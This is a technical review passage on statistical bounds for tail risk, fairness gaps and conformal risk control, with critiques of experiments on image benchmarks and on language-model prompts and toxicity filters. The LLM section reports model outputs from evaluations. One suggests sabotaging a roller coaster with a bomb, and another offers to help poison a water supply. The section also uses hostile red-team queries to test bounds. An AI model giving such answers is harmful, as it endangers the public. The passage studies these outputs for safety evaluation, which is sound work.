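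With 500 losses, each bound is based on about 50 tail cases. The two bounds hold together with probability of at least about 0.90, or at least 0.95 if each one uses δ = 0.025. Snell and colleagues introduce the experiment as a way to equalise risk across groups, but both bounds are upper bounds, so they could hold while one group's CVaR is several times the other's.

### The smallest group sets the limit

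Suppose a developer uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference between two groups' mean losses, with losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05 divided by four. A group of 10,000 adds 0.015 to the observed difference and a group of 100 adds 0.148, for a total of 0.163. Collecting a million losses from the larger group would reduce that total only to 0.150.

No bound is possible for very small groups. At the same δ, a group needs at least 7 losses for a two-sided bound on its median and 42 for an upper bound on its 0.9-quantile. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a random sample needs about 4,200 cases to include 42 from that group on average. Sampling each group separately avoids the need for such a large sample, if the developer can find the group's members.

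Guarantees on average loss also require a minimum number of cases. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that if a group has nₖ calibration cases and nₖ + 1 is below B/α, any valid deterministic rule that uses only the group's own data must choose the most cautious setting, even when all nₖ losses are 0. At B = 1 and α = 0.05, the group needs at least 19 calibration cases to allow a less cautious setting. The proof considers nₖ + 1 cases, one with loss B and the rest with loss 0. Each is equally likely to be the next case, so the next case has loss B with probability 1/(nₖ + 1), which is above α/B, and a less cautious rule would have an average loss above α.

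Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, many of which would have too few cases to calibrate on. Calibrating on each attribute's group separately, and letting the groups overlap, keeps the samples larger but gives no guarantee for the combinations. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that large differences can remain between finer strata even when each broad group has its guarantee. It also shows that comparing whole groups can give a different result from comparing them within strata, because the groups contain different mixes of strata.

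Methods that cover groups not specified in advance give less precise bounds. *ReCIRC* (2026) bounds the risk of any group by a common limit plus an error term that grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. In the version based on the mean squared error of an estimated risk, the error term for a group with 1 percent of the population is ten times that for the whole population. No such method protects a group that was absent from the calibration population. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) computes a threshold for each known type of machine or image generator and uses the most cautious one, but notes that this gives no formal guarantee for new types.

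Small groups also make it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) bases its certificate on whether the confidence interval for each group's disparity contains zero. An interval from a handful of cases is usually wide enough to contain zero, so a group can pass because there is little data on it. An upper bound on the gap instead gets larger with less data.

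### Experiments with optimised bands

The main experiment of Deng and colleagues uses CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. They varied one parameter of a pre-trained toxicity classifier to get 50 candidates and scored each by the squared error of its predicted probability. The groups were comments mentioning black women, white women, black men and white men. They chose a candidate by the sum of the average of the group means and the largest gap between the groups' smoothed medians (averages of the quantiles near 0.5). They divided δ = 0.05 equally among the 200 pairs of candidate and group. The last column comes from 100,000 further comments.

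| Quantity and sample per group | DKW | Berk-Jones | Optimised | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group mean, 100 | 0.368 | 0.345 | 0.327 | 0.204 |
| Largest median gap, 100 | 0.909 | 0.075 | 0.016 | 0.00004 |
| Average group mean, 200 | 0.322 | 0.312 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| Largest median gap, 200 | 0.970 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

Optimisation cut the gap bound by nearly 80 percent with 100 comments per group, but it cut the total of the two terms by only 3 percent with 200 per group. The DKW bound on the gap was worse with 200 comments than with 100, which suggests noise or a fault in that baseline, so the comparison with Berk-Jones is more informative. The test also involved almost no disparity, since the groups' median losses were practically identical. A median would stay low even if the classifier failed badly on a third of one group's comments.

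A second test used only 100 comments mentioning black women, with δ = 0.01 and a maximum loss of 1. The bound on the CVaR at level 0.75 was 0.912 with the Berk-Jones band, 0.864 with the truncated band and 0.855 with the optimised band. The optimised band was only slightly better than the truncated one on the CVaR, but it gave a much tighter bound on the mean, even though it had been optimised for the CVaR. It bounded the mean by 0.23, compared with 0.25 for Berk-Jones and 0.50 for the truncated band.

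Two further experiments used inequality measures to choose thresholds. In the first, a model had to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells had received, using images from the RxRx1 dataset. With 2,500 images and 50 thresholds, Deng and colleagues minimised a bound on the mean loss plus 0.2 times the Gini coefficient, and got a more equal distribution of losses than by minimising the mean alone. The cases are images, so this is not evidence about fairness between people. The second experiment used film ratings from MovieLens, with one loss per user, and compared two of 100 thresholds. The threshold with the smaller bound on the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 spread the loss more evenly, including within age and gender groups that the method had not used. The sample was 2,000 users according to the paper's text and 1,500 according to its appendix. Zollo, Deng and others later used dispersion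 bounds to choose prompts for language models.

### Whether equality is the right target

A low Gini coefficient does not imply low losses. If every user has a loss of 0.5, the coefficient is 0. System A from the earlier comparison, in which half the outputs score 0.02 and half 0.08, has a coefficient of 0.30, although it is better for everyone. If system A improves so that its 0.02s become 0s, the coefficient rises to 0.50, so a limit on inequality alone could rule out that improvement.

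A system that rarely fails can have a higher Gini coefficient, meaning more unequal losses, than one that often fails. If a share p of outputs has loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, the coefficient is G = 1 − p. A system that fails once in a million outputs therefore has a coefficient of 0.999999, and one that fails half the time has 0.5. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that making losses more equal may harm some parts of the population.

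The case for dispersion measures is that they reflect how losses are spread, which the mean does not, and that a Gini or Atkinson bound needs no demographic data. But a CVaR bound has both advantages and also reflects the level of the losses. Another way to combine level and spread is to multiply the mean by 1 + G. The product is

∫₀¹ 2p F⁻¹(p) dp

which is the expected value of the larger of two independent losses. For the four users it is 0.25 × 1.40 = 0.35. For system A it falls from 0.065 to 0.060 after the improvement. It is a distortion risk measure with weight ψ(p) = 2p, so an ordinary one-sided band is enough to bound it.

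*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for comparing groups by the ratio of their risks rather than the difference, because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when risks are low. If one group has severe failures in 0.1 percent of cases and another in 1 percent, the difference is less than one percentage point, but the second group's risk is ten times as high. Ratios of rare-event rates are very hard to bound tightly, though. With 1,000 cases from each group and those failure rates in the sample, the 95 percent upper bound on the second group's rate is about 1.7 percent and the 95 percent lower bound on the first group's is 0.005 percent, so the upper bound on the ratio is above 300.

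Whichever gap a developer controls, they also need a separate limit on the level of loss, because losses can be equal but high. *FedCF* (2025) describes Conformal Fairness, a method for prediction sets that keeps the gap in coverage between groups below a chosen value while preserving the overall coverage guarantee. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures how well image classifiers resist manipulated inputs, reports a Gini-type measure alongside the score of the worst-off class. A two-sided band covers the mean, the CVaR and the Gini coefficient together, so a developer can set a limit for each. Adding them into one objective, as in the RxRx1 experiment, is riskier because a lower Gini coefficient can offset a higher average loss. With a weight of 0.2 on the Gini coefficient, a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 would justify raising the average loss by 0.1.

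## Experiments on image and text benchmarks

A proof can establish that a bound fails at most 5 percent of the time, but not how far above the true risk the bound usually lies. If the proof holds only for large samples, the failure rate at 200 samples is also unknown. Researchers measure the gap and the failure rate by running the methods many times on labelled data.

### One pool of data, many random splits

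Each benchmark starts with a trained model and a pool of labelled cases not used in training. Each trial has four steps.

1. Split the pool at random into a calibration part and a test part.
2. Run the method on the calibration part to get a threshold for the model's scores and, usually, a bound on the risk at that threshold.
3. Compute the same risk measure on the test part.
4. Record whether the test value is within the bound (or within α, if the limit was fixed beforehand) and how far below it lies.

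Researchers then repeat the split on the same pool, often 1,000 times. The share of trials in which the bound held estimates the coverage, and the average distance between the bound and the test value measures the looseness. Coverage alone is not enough, because a bound of 1 on a loss that never exceeds 1 always holds but is useless.

Most of the benchmarks concern prediction sets, which contain every label whose score from the model passes a threshold. Three datasets come up repeatedly: MS-COCO, photographs that may show any of 80 kinds of object; Go Emotions, Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions; and colonoscopy images in which the model marks the pixels that belong to a polyp.

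### How loose the band-based bounds were

Snell and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on MS-COCO with δ = 0.05. In each trial they calibrated on 500 photographs, tested on another 1,500, and chose the threshold with the lowest bound from 500 candidates. Their loss is half the share of objects in the photograph that are left out of the predicted set, plus half the share of absent objects that are included in it.

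| Measure | Tightest method | Guarantee | Test value | Loosest guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| VaR at level 0.9 | Single order statistic | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.968 |
| VaR interval, 0.85 to 0.95 | Two-sided truncated Berk-Jones | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.744 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 | 1.000 |

The best guarantee exceeded the test value by 15 percent for the mean, 26 percent for the VaR and 102 percent for the CVaR. Most of the CVaR gap comes from assuming a maximum loss of 1. The minimum amount this assumption adds to the bound would be a third as large with one fixed threshold instead of 500. A maximum of 1 is also conservative for this loss, because a set that misses every object but includes no wrong ones has a loss of only 0.5. For a loss near 1, the set would also have to include nearly all the absent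 objects.

The VaR guarantee of 0.968 is so high because it comes from a bound on the mean. The same method bounded the mean by 0.097, and Markov's inequality at level 0.9 multiplies that bound by ten. The DKW method's CVaR bound was 1 at every threshold, so it could not be used to choose among them. The measured CVaR was then exactly 0.500 in every trial, which is the loss of a set that contains all 80 objects or none.

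Tightening the bound improved the guarantee much more than the system's measured performance. The truncated band gave a CVaR guarantee of 0.419, compared with 0.453 for the full Berk-Jones band. The measured CVaR fell only from 0.208 to 0.207, because both bands led to almost the same thresholds.

The choice of target measure had a larger effect. On Go Emotions, with a Berk-Jones band throughout, the threshold with the lowest bound on the mean had a CVaR guarantee of 0.700. Choosing the threshold with the lowest CVaR bound instead reduced that guarantee to 0.570 but raised the guarantee on the mean from 0.147 to 0.241. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of single objects from 100 classes. The CVaR guarantee fell from 0.664 to 0.627, while the guarantee on the mean more than doubled, from 0.156 to 0.353.

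The bounds rarely failed. For the CVaR on MS-COCO, no method's bound fell below the test value in any of the 1,000 trials, although the confidence bands used to compute the bounds failed in up to 0.5 percent of them. With a single fixed threshold, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Berk-Jones bands on CIFAR-100 and Go Emotions failed in 2 to 4.3 percent of trials, close to the permitted 5 percent. The bounds on the VaR interval failed in at most 0.5 percent.

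### A comparison with 200 calibration cases

Shi and colleagues instead fixed the limit in advance, requiring with 90 percent confidence that the CVaR at level 0.8 be at most 0.4. For each dataset, they calibrated on 200 cases and tested on 500, and repeated this 1,000 times. The loss was the share of true labels (or polyp pixels) that the prediction set missed. The gap in the table is the average distance between the test CVaR and 0.4.

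| Dataset | Truncated Berk-Jones: coverage | Gap | L-statistic: coverage | Occupancy: coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 100% | 0.324 | 84.4% | 93.5% | 0.120 |
| MS-COCO | 100% | 0.325 | 84.1% | 95.9% | 0.082 |
| Go Emotions | 100% | 0.336 | 84.4% | 92.5% | 0.139 |

With the Berk-Jones band, the measured CVaR was less than a fifth of the permitted 0.4. Being this conservative makes the prediction sets larger and therefore less useful. On MS-COCO, the average set contained 6.8 objects with the band and 3.3 with the occupancy method. On Go Emotions, it contained 11.1 of the 28 emotions with the band and 5.4 with the occupancy method.

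Part of the band's gap may be avoidable. For a yes-or-no loss, a rough calculation puts the gap of a truncated band with 200 cases and δ = 0.1 at about 0.2. Bonferroni's correction for a few hundred thresholds would account for the rest. The procedure of Snell and colleagues includes that correction, but it is unnecessary here because this loss can only fall as the set grows, so the one-point argument of Bates and colleagues applies. Shi and colleagues do not say whether they applied the correction.

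The headline result, a 78.64 percent smaller gap, is the best of six comparisons and was measured on MS-COCO for the interval of VaR levels from 0.85 to 0.95. On Go Emotions, the reduction for the same measure was 36 percent. For the CVaR, it was between 59 and 75 percent. The advantage persisted across four image models, where the average gap for the VaR interval fell from 0.347 to 0.075.

The occupancy method's coverage was above the required 90 percent in all six comparisons, although its proof has a doubtful step. The lowest coverage was 90.4 percent, for the VaR interval on MS-COCO. Shi and colleagues attribute the excess to jumps in the loss. For example, an image with three objects can only have a loss of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. On 5,000 artificial cases with losses drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, coverage approached 90 percent as the calibration sample grew. In their test of on-average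 control, the average CVaR was between 0.379 and 0.387 for a limit of 0.4 and between 0.077 and 0.088 for a limit of 0.1.

### Did the L-statistic method fail?

The L-statistic method of Chen and colleagues bounds the risk of the whole population, but the benchmark checked that bound against the risk on 500 test cases. That difference alone lowers the expected coverage. Shi and colleagues instead treat the method's 84 percent coverage as evidence that it is invalid with small samples, and they leave out its gaps and set sizes for that reason.

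The method picks the threshold at which the sample CVaR R̂ of the n calibration cases plus the normal margin zσ/√n equals α, with z = 1.28 for 90 percent confidence. A trial counts as a success if the CVaR of the m test cases, R_test, is at most α, or in other words if

R_test − R̂ ≤ zσ/√n

The margin on the right allows for the error in R̂ only, but R_test has an error of its own, with standard deviation σ/√m. The difference on the left therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(1/n + 1/m). Under a normal approximation, the probability of success is

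Φ( z / √(1 + n/m) )

where Φ is the normal CDF. With n = 200 and m = 500 this is Φ(1.28 / 1.18) = Φ(1.08), or 86 percent. So a method that covered the population risk exactly 90 percent of the time would have scored about 86 percent in this benchmark.

| Test cases per trial | Expected score of an exact 90% population bound, n = 200 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 82% |
| 500 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 89.6% |

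The benchmark's pool contains 5,427 labelled Go Emotions comments, so testing on all those left over after calibration would have removed nearly the whole effect.

About two-thirds of the shortfall from 90 percent therefore comes from the scoring. The remaining two percentage points are probably real. The chance error in one coverage figure from 1,000 trials is about 1.1 points, but all three datasets scored below 86 percent, and together they are nearly three standard errors below it. This is likely partly because a sample CVaR tends to be too low, and more so for 200 cases than for 500. A score of 84 percent corresponds to about 88 percent coverage of the population risk.

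The experiments probably used a correct variance formula, so the misprint that Shi and colleagues repeat in their text is unlikely to explain the low coverage. For the CVaR at level 0.8 and 200 cases, the misprinted formula gives a margin of about 0.022 whatever the losses are. The occupancy method's gaps had standard deviations across trials of 0.050 on MS-COCO, 0.062 on polyps and 0.074 on Go Emotions, which gives an idea of how much R_test − R̂ varies. With that much variation, a margin of 0.022 would have produced coverage of only 61 to 67 percent. The observed coverage was 84 percent, much closer to the 86 percent expected from the correct variance.

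A developer who cares about the next 500 cases can widen the L-statistic's margin by a factor of √(1 + n/m), here 1.18, to account for them. The occupancy method takes m as an input, so its guarantee already applies to the quantity the benchmark measured. A fair comparison would widen the L-statistic's margin in this way and report the gaps of both methods.

### Training a model to meet the limit

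Yeh and colleagues tested whether training can reduce the performance a model loses when it must meet a risk limit. Their polyp experiment controls the mean share of polyp pixels missed, not a tail measure. When they calibrated an existing model to miss at most 1 percent of polyp pixels on average, it wrongly marked as many as 80 percent of the healthy pixels as polyp. Fine-tuning the model to account for the limit reduced the false positive rate by 23 to 42 percent on average, depending on the limit, and the share of missed pixels stayed within the limit.

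In the CVaR experiment, a battery operator buys and sells electricity over 24 hours using a model's price forecasts. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, scales the whole trading plan, and the loss is the money lost on the trades. Yeh and colleagues ran each combination of CVaR level (0.9, 0.95 and 0.99) and limit (2, 5 and 10) with 10 random seeds. Training with the limit raised the profit objective by 7.2 to 22.6 percent over calibration alone. Fine-tuning for profit without the limit brought no improvement once the limit applied.

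The average CVaR was about 20 to 35 percent below the limit in all nine combinations of limit and level. For a limit of 2, it was 1.6 at level 0.9 and 1.3 at level 0.99. Stricter levels reduced the profit objective, which fell from 8.6 at level 0.9 to 1.8 at level 0.99 for the same limit.

The proof assumes a maximum loss, which Yeh and colleagues set to 100λ because no loss in their training and validation sets was larger. An unprecedented price spike could cause a larger loss, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

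They also report that the results hardly depend on the threshold t in the CVaR formula. Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because one test changed t by 10 or 50 percent when the best t was 0 or close to it at levels 0.9 and 0.95. At those levels, t barely moved. At level 0.99, where t was well above 0, halving it lowered the profit objective from 1.8 to 1.5 for a limit of 2. They also found that absolute changes in t had little effect.

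### Random weights applied to tail measures

In *Spectral Conformal Risk Control*, Kazemi Esfeh, Yan and colleagues (2026) draw random weights as in Gaffke's method and apply them directly to spectral risks, the distortion risk measures that weight worse losses at least as heavily as better ones. A frequentist guarantee for this approach has been proved for the mean but not for the CVaR.

Read literally, their main theorem guarantees a safe threshold for every calibration sample, apart from a 0.1 percent chance of simulation error. No such method can achieve this, because a calibration sample that happens to miss the bad cases will always lead to an unsafe threshold. The proof uses the true CDF values at the calibration losses, but the algorithm replaces them with independent random numbers. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the tail versions.

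The table shows the average size of prediction sets on ImageNet, where a set can contain up to 1,000 classes, for a risk limit of 0.1. The loss is 1 if the set misses the right class and 0 otherwise. The mixed measure puts 95 percent of the weight on the mean and 5 percent on the CVaR at level 0.9.

| Method and target | 256 calibration images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, mean on average | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
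| Random weights, mean with 95% confidence | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Procedure of Bates and colleagues, mean with 95% confidence | 33.0 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Random weights, mixed measure with 95% confidence | 14.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |

For the mean, random weights gave a high-probability guarantee with sets only slightly larger than those of the on-average rule. With 256 images, the sets were a quarter the size of those from Bates and colleagues' procedure. These results support using Gaffke's bound in small samples.

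The mixed measure is less informative on this loss. If a share p of sets miss the right class, the CVaR at level 0.9 is 10p (as long as p is at most 0.1), and the mixture is 0.95p + 0.5p = 1.45p. Limiting the mixture to 0.1 therefore limits p to 0.069, while limiting the full CVaR divides the permitted error rate by ten. With the image-text model CLIP on ImageNet, average set size rose from 4.8 classes under ordinary conformal prediction to 101 under a CVaR limit. Because a yes-or-no loss does not distinguish severe failures from mild ones, this experiment in effect tests a stricter limit on the mean rather than a tail measure.

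Some of the published experiments appear to have problems. At a limit of 0.01, several versions of the method returned all 1,000 classes even with 5,000 calibration images, although a valid bound on the mean would accept a threshold with about 38 errors. A different scoring rule gave sets of 31 classes for the same mean target, so the grid of thresholds was plausibly too coarse for the first scores. The supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* also lists a CVaR of 0.053 for a version of CLIP whose sets miss the right class 7.2 percent of the time. The CVaR of a loss cannot be below its mean, so the supplement's CVaR column cannot measure the tail of the same loss. The large reductions in tail risk that the supplement attributes to adapting the model therefore remain unproven.

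On MS-COCO, Kazemi Esfeh and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images, a risk limit of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. When they grouped images by the model's confidence, the risk exceeded the limit in 1.4 percent of 1,000 trials with 8 groups and 2.6 percent with 16, which is consistent with an ordinary 95 percent guarantee.

### The limits of a single pool

Repeated splits are good at exposing a method that is badly wrong on the data at hand. If a method that should fail 5 percent of the time actually fails 10 percent, 1,000 trials will show about 100 failures instead of 50, far beyond chance. Ten trials would be nearly useless for this, since even a method that fails 5 percent of the time gets through ten without a failure in 60 percent of cases. (Yeh and colleagues' guarantee is about an average, for which ten seeds are more informative.)

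However, the 1,000 splits all reuse the same dataset. The polyp pool of Shi and colleagues has 798 images, so any two test sets of 500 share 313 images on average. If the pool contains unusually few hard cases, every split is affected. The chance errors quoted above therefore describe how well the trials measure coverage on this pool, not on all colonoscopy images.

The pools also represent only a few loss distributions, and several papers use the same ones. The L-statistic's coverage was close to its target on three of them, but it can be much lower when severe failures are rare. Searching for distributions where the bound fails, as in Abraham's enumeration, tests a distribution-free claim better than adding another image dataset, though such a search can refute the claim but not prove it.

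The benchmarks do not reach far into the tail. The CVaR at level 0.8 with 200 calibration cases averages over 40 of them, and the CVaR at level 0.9 on 1,500 test photographs averages over 150. At level 0.999, those photographs would contain 1.5 tail cases, too few for a useful check. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases is probably missing from a pool of 2,000. If so, it is also missing from all 1,000 splits of that pool, and the trials would show perfect coverage however severe the failure is.

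Random splitting also guarantees that calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. Electricity prices change from year to year, but a random split of past days puts similar days on both sides. Kazemi Esfeh and colleagues show the effect of a mismatch on MS-COCO, where they calibrated with weights that count images with few objects more heavily. The risk on the weighted population exceeded the limit of 0.1 in 2.8 percent of trials. On the unweighted population, the same thresholds exceeded it in 85.6 percent of trials, far more than the 5 percent that the 95 percent guarantee allows, though the average risk was only slightly above the limit, at 0.108.

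Another test used artificial losses whose right tail differed between calibration and test data. The limit was 0.4, and the measured risk was 0.011 for conformal risk control and 0.000 for the paper's own method. Both were far below the limit, so the shift was too mild to expose a failure.

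## Experiments on language model prompts and generated text

Unlike benchmark photographs and comments, a chatbot's reply doesn't come with a correct label, so a person or another model has to score it. A guarantee then covers whatever that scorer measures. The developer also has different settings to choose, and two studies have tested the main ones, which are the instructions the model receives with every query and a filter on its answers.

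### Certifying a prompt

A system prompt is text that the developer adds to every query, such as an instruction to be friendly and accurate. Developers often write several and keep the one with the best average score on a validation set. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) describe a method for certifying candidate prompts. It collects the model's answers to the same validation queries under each prompt, computes an upper bound on the chosen risk measure for each, and returns the prompts whose bound is at most α. With probability at least 1−δ, the true risk of every returned prompt is at most α. The developer can then deploy the one with the most helpful answers.

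The experiments use the bounds from earlier sections, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of prompts. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model behind a commercial API, as long as the provider does not change the model unannounced. The developer must also deploy the model at the sampling temperature used for validation, because temperature controls how random the answers are.

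| Task | Model | Scored queries | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (MBPP) | Code Llama 7B | 500 | Mean |
| Chatbot queries (Anthropic HH) | Flan-T5-XXL, 11.3 billion parameters | 3,500 | VaR at level 0.925 |
| Hostile chatbot queries (Anthropic Red Team) | Flan-T5-XXL | 40,000 from the ordinary dataset | Median |
| Summaries of patients' questions (MeQSum) | Falcon 40B Instruct | 500 | Gini coefficient |

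None of the four experiments bounds a CVaR, although the framework covers it.

In the programming experiment, the model writes ten programs for each problem. The loss is 0 if at least one program passes all the tests and 1 otherwise. Over 100 random draws of 500 problems, with δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound was close to the average loss on the remaining problems, and the Hoeffding bound was looser. If 100 of 500 problems fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.255 on the failure rate, and the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.232. The bound in this experiment applies to the best of ten attempts, which can be far better than the single attempt a user sees. For example, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.2, at least one of ten succeeds 89 percent of the time.

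The chatbot experiment has 20 candidate prompts. The loss is the answer's toxicity score from Detoxify, a classifier that rates text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar faults. The developer wants at least 92.5 percent of answers to score at most 0.05. Dividing δ = 0.05 among the 20 prompts means each bound has to hold with probability 0.9975. At that confidence, even a bound based on a single order statistic would reject any prompt for which much more than 6 percent of the 3,500 validation answers score above 0.05. The Berk-Jones band that Zollo and colleagues used is stricter still.

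A second model scored the helpfulness of the answers. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful of the certified prompts stayed within it. The two prompts differ by only a few words. One tells the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the other to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. Few developers would guess from the wording which is safer, so it is worth measuring toxicity.

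To illustrate the difference, Zollo and colleagues show the answer at the 0.925-quantile under each prompt. With the first prompt, it is a suggestion to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb, and with the second, it is a remark about honky-tonk bars. This comparison is weak evidence about the tail, because under the limit 7.5 percent of answers can still be as toxic as the scale allows, and the honky-tonk answer is not informative about those.

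The score is a weaker part of the experiment because Detoxify rated only the answer, without the question. In one example from the appendix, Flan-T5-XXL answers a question about poisoning a water supply by offering to help and asking what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. The reply contains no insult or threat, so a classifier given only the reply would probably rate it as harmless. The appendix also lists 50 system prompts, and the paper does not explain how the 20 used in the experiment were chosen. A correction for 20 prompts is enough only if that choice did not depend on the validation scores.

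In the medical experiment the loss is 1 minus the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. The prompt with the best average score did not meet the limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient. The best certified prompt spread the loss more evenly but had a lower average score. The more even spread is a benefit only if the losses of the worst-served patients fell, since adding the same amount to every loss also lowers the Gini coefficient. The bound uses the two-sided band of Deng and colleagues, which holds with probability 1−2δ instead of the stated 1−δ, so the confidence may be lower than claimed.

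Sometimes no prompt passes. LLaMA 2 7B scored about 0.15 to 0.20 on ROUGE-L for two news summarisation datasets, a loss of 0.80 to 0.85, and the tail bounds were too close to the maximum of 1 to be useful. Zollo and colleagues conclude that an organisation in this position should improve the model first.

### Reweighting the validation data

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise its doctors' notes. It has summaries from another hospital that have already been scored, but it has no reference summaries for its own recent notes, which include more cases of flu and fewer of heat exhaustion. Zollo and colleagues extend the confidence bands to this situation, called covariate shift, in which the inputs have a different distribution in deployment but the distribution of the loss for any given input is the same.

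The weight w(x) of an input x is its probability density in deployment divided by its density in the validation data. The method has five steps.

1. Train a classifier to tell validation inputs from deployment inputs, and derive from it an interval for w(x) that holds for all inputs at once with probability at least 1−δ_w. The estimate ŵ(x) is the midpoint of the interval.
2. Keep each validation case with probability ŵ(x)/b, where b is at least as large as every estimated weight. The cases that remain are distributed approximately like the deployment inputs.
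3. Compute a confidence band from the remaining losses.
4. Lower the band to allow for errors in the weights.
5. Compute the risk measure on the lowered band, which is valid with probability at least 1−δ−δ_w.

In step 4, Zollo and colleagues lower the band by ε/(1−ε), where ε is the width of the widest interval. If every estimated weight is within ε of the true one, any probability computed from the estimates is off by at most this amount. But the midpoint of an interval is never more than half its width from the truth, so the smaller correction ε/(2−ε) would be enough. (The printed formula then takes the minimum of the lowered band and 0, which would make the band useless. It should be the maximum.)

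The correction damages bounds on tail measures much more than bounds on the median, because it lowers the band by the same amount everywhere. The corrected band never rises above 1 − ε/(1−ε), and the remaining probability must be assigned to the maximum loss. With ε = 0.02 and losses between 0 and 1, this probability covers 2 percent of all cases, or 41 percent of the worst 5 percent, so the bound on the CVaR at level 0.95 is at least 0.41 whatever the losses are. At ε = 0.048, that bound is 1. The bound on the median is informative as long as ε is below one third.

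Step 2 can also discard most of the data, because on average only n/b of the n cases remain. If one type of attack makes up 0.1 percent of the validation queries and 20 percent of the deployment queries, its weight is 200. With b = 200, about 200 of 40,000 cases remain.

Besides covariate shift, the guarantee assumes that the unscored deployment inputs are independent draws from the population the model will face, and that the two densities are smooth enough for the intervals in step 1 to be valid. Every kind of input that occurs in deployment must also occur in the validation data, because reweighting cannot make up for missing inputs.

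The experiment treated the Red Team dataset, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot, as the deployment population. The method bounded the median toxicity of answers under one fixed prompt with 90 percent confidence, using 40,000 scored queries from the ordinary dataset and 38,961 unscored Red Team queries.

| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, no reweighting | 0.00078 |
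| Bound after reweighting | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out hostile queries | 0.00083 |

The bound was slightly too low without reweighting. Reweighting made it hold, but the bound was then nearly 19 times the measured value. One run cannot show how often the bound holds. The median is also an odd target for hostile queries, because half of the answers can score below 0.001 while many others are very bad.

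### Filtering answers by a machine score

Chen and colleagues leave the prompt unchanged and calibrate the toxicity filter from the first section, which keeps the answers whose machine score is below λ. They drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages, and had LLaMA 2 7B write 40 continuations of each at temperature 0.8. From each set of 40, they kept only answers whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, was below 2.61 and whose ROUGE-L overlap with the answers already kept was at most 0.26. Both cut-offs are the medians over all answers. They kept at most 32 answers per prompt.

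The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers that pass. This loss is monotone in λ because raising λ can only add answers to the set, and adding an answer cannot lower a maximum. An average would not be monotone. Suppose a prompt has two answers, one with machine score 0.1 and human score 0.6, and one with machine score 0.3 and human score 0. At λ = 0.2 only the first passes, and the average human score is 0.6. At λ = 0.4 the filter is more permissive and both pass, so the average falls to 0.3 while the maximum stays at 0.6.

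The guarantee on the maximum also holds for any single answer the developer chooses from those that pass, such as the one with the lowest machine score or the most informative one, because its human rating cannot exceed the worst in the set. But the guarantee is conservative for a user who sees only one answer. If each answer that passes has an independent 1 percent chance of being severely toxic, a set of 32 contains a severely toxic answer 27 percent of the time. The CVaR of the worst answer at level 0.9 is then 1, while that of a single answer is 0.1.

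Chen and colleagues used the original Detoxify classifier in place of human raters. As the machine scorer, they used three copies of Detoxify that they had retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in a large dataset. The rank correlation between a copy's scores and the original's, which would be 1 if both ranked the answers identically and 0 if the rankings were unrelated, was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78. This let them easily vary how much the two scorers disagreed, but it does not test whether Detoxify agrees with people.

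### Results by method, level and scorer

Each run used 6,000 prompts for calibration and 4,000 for testing, with δ = 0.05. The limits α ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, and the levels β were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Chen and colleagues compared their L-statistic bound, which adds a normal margin to the sample estimate, with bounds from a DKW band and a Berk-Jones band.

All three methods kept the average measured CVaR below the limit at every level and for every machine scorer. The L-statistic came closest to the limit, followed by the Berk-Jones band and then the DKW band. The L-statistic's distance from the limit hardly changed with β, while both bands became more conservative as β rose. The ranking was the same for VaR, and the L-statistic's measured values were almost exactly at the limit.

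Much of the pattern arises because each band must assign the maximum loss to the probability above its highest step. Its CVaR bound therefore has a minimum, even if every calibration loss is 0. The table gives this minimum for 6,000 prompts and a maximum loss of 1, using the two-sided DKW constant in the paper. The Berk-Jones figures are rough.

| Level β | DKW band | Berk-Jones band |
|---|---|---|
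| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.01 |

At level 0.9, the DKW band therefore cannot certify the strictest limit, 0.15, at any threshold, even one that blocks every answer. The L-statistic has no such minimum, which is also why it fails when a sample contains no severe cases.

Toxic answers were common in this experiment. After dropping the 10 percent of prompts with the most toxic answers, Chen and colleagues still found a CVaR of about 0.36 among the rest. At level 0.9, the calibration sample contained 600 tail cases. These conditions suit a normal approximation. The results support the method for failures that occur in several percent of cases, but provide no evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000.

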